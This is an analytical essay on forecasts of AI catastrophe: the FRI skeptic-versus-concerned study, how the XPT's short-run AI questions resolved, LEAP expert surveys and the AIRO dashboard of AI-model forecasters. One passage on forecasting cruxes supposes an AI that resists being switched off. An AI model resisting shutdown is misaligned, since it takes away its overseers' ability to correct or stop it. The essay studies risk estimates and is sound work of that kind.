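A finding of dangerous capabilities would multiply the median skeptic's estimate by ten but narrow the gap of about 25 percentage points by less than one point. If the deadline passed without such a finding, the concerned group's estimate would fall slightly, to 22.8%, and the skeptics' would not change. Neither result would bring the two sides close to agreement. FRI also calculated the expected effect for every pairing of a skeptic with a concerned participant. For the middle pair, the gap would shrink by roughly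 5%, from 22.7 points to about 21.5.

That figure is for a single question. FRI did not ask how people would react if several surprising things happened together, so a run of alarming or reassuring events could close more of the gap. The researchers may also have missed better questions. With 22 participants and mostly ten-minute answers, only a few of the rankings are reliable. Still, six of the questions made no difference to the median person on either side, including whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year until 2030 and whether the US government would require AI systems to undergo testing before release. Pointing to growth figures is therefore unlikely to persuade most people in either camp about AI risk.

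For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Skeptics would take a shift among superforecasters seriously, but the median skeptic would not change their forecast at all if prominent alignment researchers halved their estimates. The concerned group would respond to both, though much more to the researchers. This could be conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would take a change of mind by someone they trust as a sign that important new evidence had appeared. Either way, the two groups disagreed about whose judgement deserved more weight, which helps to explain why the XPT's experts and superforecasters could read each other's forecasts for months without changing their own.

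Participants' commitments to update are also less binding than they appear, because people can read the same question differently. Asked about an AI that resists being switched off, a concerned participant may picture a system holding out against powerful governments, while a skeptic may picture a minor incident that barely fits the wording. If such an event happens, a skeptic who had promised to update can say, perhaps sincerely, that it was not what they had in mind. This makes it hard to use the cruxes as a clear test of motivated reasoning.

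### Longer timescales and deeper assumptions

Rosenberg and colleagues found much more support for the hypothesis that the groups disagreed about the longer term. Both groups expected powerful AI. The skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group gave an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans cognitively in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. Some skeptics added that an AI would also need physical abilities to do great harm, and that many less common tasks would still require people.

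The Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Some of that gap may come from the question's wording. A reader of the institute's summary asked whether the question covered people who defer to AI advisers that faithfully serve their interests, or people who gradually turn themselves into artificial intelligences.

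The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that at least one of three very bad outcomes would happen within the next 1,000 years: human extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the population because of misaligned AI, or a fall in average human wellbeing below 4 out of 10 because of AI misalignment, accidents or misuse. Karger concludes that much of the disagreement is about when AI will become dangerous. Many skeptics regarded their own numbers as worryingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

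The agreement is real, but timing can't fully explain it, because FRI both lengthened the period and widened the set of outcomes. If skeptics spread their 30% evenly over 1,000 years, a little over 2% would fall before 2100, almost twenty times the 0.12% they gave for existential catastrophe by then. Either they expect very little of the danger this century, or much of their 30% is for outcomes that humanity would survive. These forecasts are also the hardest to trust, since nobody has a record of predicting anything 1,000 years ahead.

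The final hypothesis was that the groups' worldviews differed in ways that went beyond AI. Skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes the rapid extinction of a numerous and widespread species unlikely. The concerned group started from the fact that when humans, a more intelligent species, spread across the continents, many of the large mammals on most of them died out. Both groups used history to set a prior, and no event in AI development before 2030 would show which history is the right one to use.

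The two sides also trusted different kinds of argument. Concerned participants were willing to rely on chains of theoretical reasoning about an advanced AI's goals and behaviour. Skeptics thought such reasoning a poor guide to the future and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems, which is why the METR question could shift their forecasts at all. The evidence for this hypothesis comes mostly from what people wrote and said during the study, so it can't show how much of the gap this difference explains, or whether it caused the forecasts or developed after them. FRI noticed that the skeptics spent longer on each question and met more deadlines. Some early readers of the report guessed that the concerned group would score higher on openness to experience, but nobody in the study took a personality test.

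## What scored questions and newer forecasts add

Neither group persuaded the other, so anyone who uses the XPT's forecasts has to decide how much weight to give each group. Two partial track records might help: how well participants predicted each other's answers and the short-run questions that have since resolved.

### The best reciprocal scorers

Participants earned reciprocal scores by predicting what superforecasters and experts would say about each long-run risk. Hadshar compares the top fifth of scorers in each group with the whole group. The table shows the median forecasts for both.

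| Event by 2100 | All superforecasters | Best-scoring superforecasters (16) | All AI experts | Best-scoring AI experts (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

The best-scoring experts gave forecasts much closer to the superforecasters' than to the other experts', and their median forecast for extinction was lower than that of superforecasters as a whole. If people who predict others well also predict the world well, this favours the low forecasts. Hadshar mentions evidence of this link on short-range questions, but nobody can yet test it on long-range ones. Five experts are also a very small sample.

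The superforecasters also scored higher because they predicted other superforecasters' views better than the experts did, an advantage that may have little to do with AI. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' views. Better general judgement should have helped the superforecasters predict both groups' views. Familiarity explains the pattern more easily, since many superforecasters know one another.

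Familiarity is a weaker explanation for why the best-scoring experts were less worried than other experts. But an expert with a low forecast could have scored better simply by assuming that everyone agreed, without knowing any more about AI or about other people. An expert who put AI extinction at 0.5% and predicted that both groups would say the same would miss the actual medians of 0.38% and 3% by about 0.1 and 2.5 percentage points. An expert at 10% who made the same assumption would miss by about 9.6 and 7 points.

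### How the short-run AI forecasts turned out

In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published its scoring of the XPT's 38 resolved questions. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
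| Score reached on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students | 2.3% | 8.6% |

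Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the experts gave each result between two and four times the superforecasters' probability. The four results are far from independent, because all of them depended on rapid improvement in language models. Treated as a single surprise, they favour the experts' view of AI progress by only about 3 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios, as if the results were independent, would give odds of about 65 to 1.

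Luck may also explain part of the experts' advantage on AI. Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did on climate technology, but there they were further from the truth. The median expert forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster said $4.50, but it cost $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air that year, experts forecast 0.60 million tonnes and superforecasters 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. If specialists generally expect their own field to advance quickly, the AI experts may have done better partly because AI did advance quickly.

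Still, forecasters have continued to underestimate AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviews the previous 18 months and finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd is a member of FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys experts and superforecasters. He had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel's forecasts were lower, but AI reached 94% by September.

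Specialists made large errors too. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open mathematical problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. As Todd notes, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in summer 2026 the best human and AI forecasters had given AI only a 5% chance of solving any of the seven that year.

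### Accuracy on the other questions

The experts made better forecasts about AI, but they were not more accurate across all 38 questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the most and least accurate groups in the XPT differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from chance. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

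But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen. Their success doesn't justify applying them to extinction, because a rule that predicts no change would get a perfect score every year until humanity died out.

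Combining forecasts helped more. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat trend extrapolation. Taking the median works well when people's mistakes cancel out, but it doesn't correct a mistake that most people share, as the AI results show.

FRI also found that the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their forecasts of risk by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Skill is hard to measure with only 38 questions, so FRI could have missed a modest relationship. Even so, the result weakens the case for trusting the best reciprocal scorers. That case assumes that their lower forecasts reflect greater accuracy, but the more accurate participants were not noticeably less worried than the rest.

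### Why faster progress does not refute a low estimate

An AI catastrophe requires AI to become powerful enough to cause one and then to kill a great many people. Benchmark scores are direct evidence only about the first condition. If a forecaster doubles the probability of sufficiently powerful AI this century and changes nothing else, the estimated risk will at most double. Doubling would raise the superforecasters' 2.13% to about 4.3%, still well below the experts' 12%. The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration could raise their estimates even less this way, because they already thought AI very likely to outperform humans by 2100.

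The surprises could still affect the second condition. If AI arrives sooner, governments and developers have less time to prepare. Forecasters who repeatedly underestimate a technology may also misjudge its dangers. That is a reason to trust the superforecasters' low numbers less, but it does not show how much higher they should be.

Forecasters have also done better on AI's effects than on its abilities. Todd notes that most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and they were right. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds the opposite pattern in the scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*, whose technical predictions mostly came true while its political and cultural ones mostly did not. Whether AI kills a tenth of humanity depends on armies, laws and companies as well as on what the technology can do, so neither the experts' better guesses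 about benchmarks nor the superforecasters' experience with politics covers the whole question.

### The questions due in 2030

The next group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1, because both groups expected that outcome. The question also depends on Bostrom's judgement, and it concerns how soon advanced AI arrives rather than how dangerous it is.

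Other questions cover when the first advanced AI will become publicly known, how much the United States will spend on computer research and development, what share of its GDP will come from software and information services, and how many people in rich countries will be in the labour force. The economic questions may be especially useful because they test whether AI's abilities are changing the wider world.

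The forecasts of AI catastrophe by 2030 can also be scored, but unless a catastrophe happens, we will learn almost nothing about which group was more accurate. Superforecasters gave it a 0.01% chance and experts 0.35%, so if it doesn't happen, the odds favouring the superforecasters' estimate over the experts' will rise by about a third of one percent.

### New forecasts from experts and AI models

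The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has since asked a different group of experts about AI catastrophe in LEAP's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. In September, FRI launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of risk forecasts made by AI models. FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the medians from both, and the table lists them beside the XPT medians.

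| Median forecast of AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AIRO's AI models, 10 September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The experts' median for 2100 is less than half what it was in 2022, but FRI surveyed a different group, so the drop does not show that any expert became less worried. The XPT figure comes from 30 people who had volunteered for months of debate about threats to humanity. LEAP's panel is larger and more varied. The 277 experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included 97 researchers at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. LEAP's panelists also spend less time on their answers, with a median of 44 minutes per survey in the first three rounds, according to *The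 Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

A small change in membership can change a panel's median a lot. If six members say 12% and five say 2%, the median is 12%. If someone who says 2% replaces one of the six, the median drops to 2%, although nobody has changed their mind.

The questions also differ in how they describe AI's role. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, LEAP asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills, within five years, "more than 10%" of the people alive when that period begins. That threshold is nearly the same as the XPT's "at least" 10%. But the report describes the catastrophe as "directly caused by AI", and AIRO requires AI to be the "proximate cause". Some forecasters might therefore exclude a terrorist attack with a pathogen that AI helped to design, even if they would have counted it under the XPT's three-page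 definition.

The forecasts for 2030 give some reason to doubt that experts have become less worried. LEAP's median is almost the same as the XPT's, but it covers about four and a half years of risk, while the XPT's covers about eight. LEAP's experts expected roughly 50% more risk per year in the near term than the XPT's experts did.

Their forecasts also depend heavily on how fast AI improves. If progress is slow and AI is still a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert gives a 2% chance of AI catastrophe by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert gives 10%, nearly as high as the XPT experts' 12%.

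FRI's report on the survey gives no superforecaster median for AI catastrophe, but it does give one for a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. Superforecasters evidently think AI can cause harm, but a disaster could meet this threshold with only 50 deaths.

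There is better evidence that superforecasters have changed their minds about AI's importance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the same question in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026. The question was how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is comparable to credit cards, 8 to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. Because the same people answered both times, this shows a real change of view, though about AI's impact rather than its dangers.

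The two groups now also expect advanced AI at about the same time. In the spring survey, both gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median superforecaster expected it by 2047 and the median expert by 2050. In the XPT's closing survey, superforecasters had given a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. Part of the difference comes from definitions, since LEAP's AGI has to outperform professionals only at non-physical work. But if superforecasters still think catastrophe is much less likely than experts do, the main reason can no longer be that they expect AI to arrive later.

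### What AI forecasters can add

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) combines forecasts from four models (GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro). Each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale, and the institute repeats the process weekly. The models' forecasts for AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra).

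The main argument for taking them seriously is that AI systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters on short-run questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that in July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. The benchmark takes some questions from regularly updated data such as share prices, and others from prediction markets and forecasting websites.

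In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. It points out that FRI last collected human forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, from superforecasters who worked mostly alone and seldom updated their answers. It also cites FRI's earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given, which suggests that the model mostly copied them.

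Newer evidence addresses the complaint about old human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) describes a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to be statistically significant. A year earlier they had won by about 20 points. Four professionals still outscored every individual AI system, but rough parity between professionals and AI on short-run questions now looks well supported.

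That parity is weak evidence about forecasts for 2100. It means AI models deserve about as much trust as superforecasters on questions that resolve soon, but superforecasters have no proven record on questions that resolve in 75 years. AIRO's median for 2100 is almost six times the XPT superforecasters' 2.13%, so forecasters with similar short-run accuracy can still disagree widely about the long run. Some of that difference may reflect four more years of news about AI.

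Alexander reports that general-purpose models, the kind AIRO uses, were about six months behind specialised forecasting systems, and that AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress, just as the best humans have. About a year earlier, FRI had found that AI models did much worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. This casts doubt on AIRO's finding that the combined forecast of catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 when it was conditional on AI capabilities improving faster over the next six months than each model had predicted.

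AIRO's figures also may not provide independent support for the XPT experts' forecasts. All four models come from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and all can find the XPT's results online. AIRO's medians are close to the XPT experts' at every date: 0.47% versus 0.35% for 2030, 6% versus 5% for 2050, and 12.3% versus 12% for 2100. This may be a coincidence, but if the models relied on the published forecasts, treating AIRO as separate evidence would count the same 30 experts twice.
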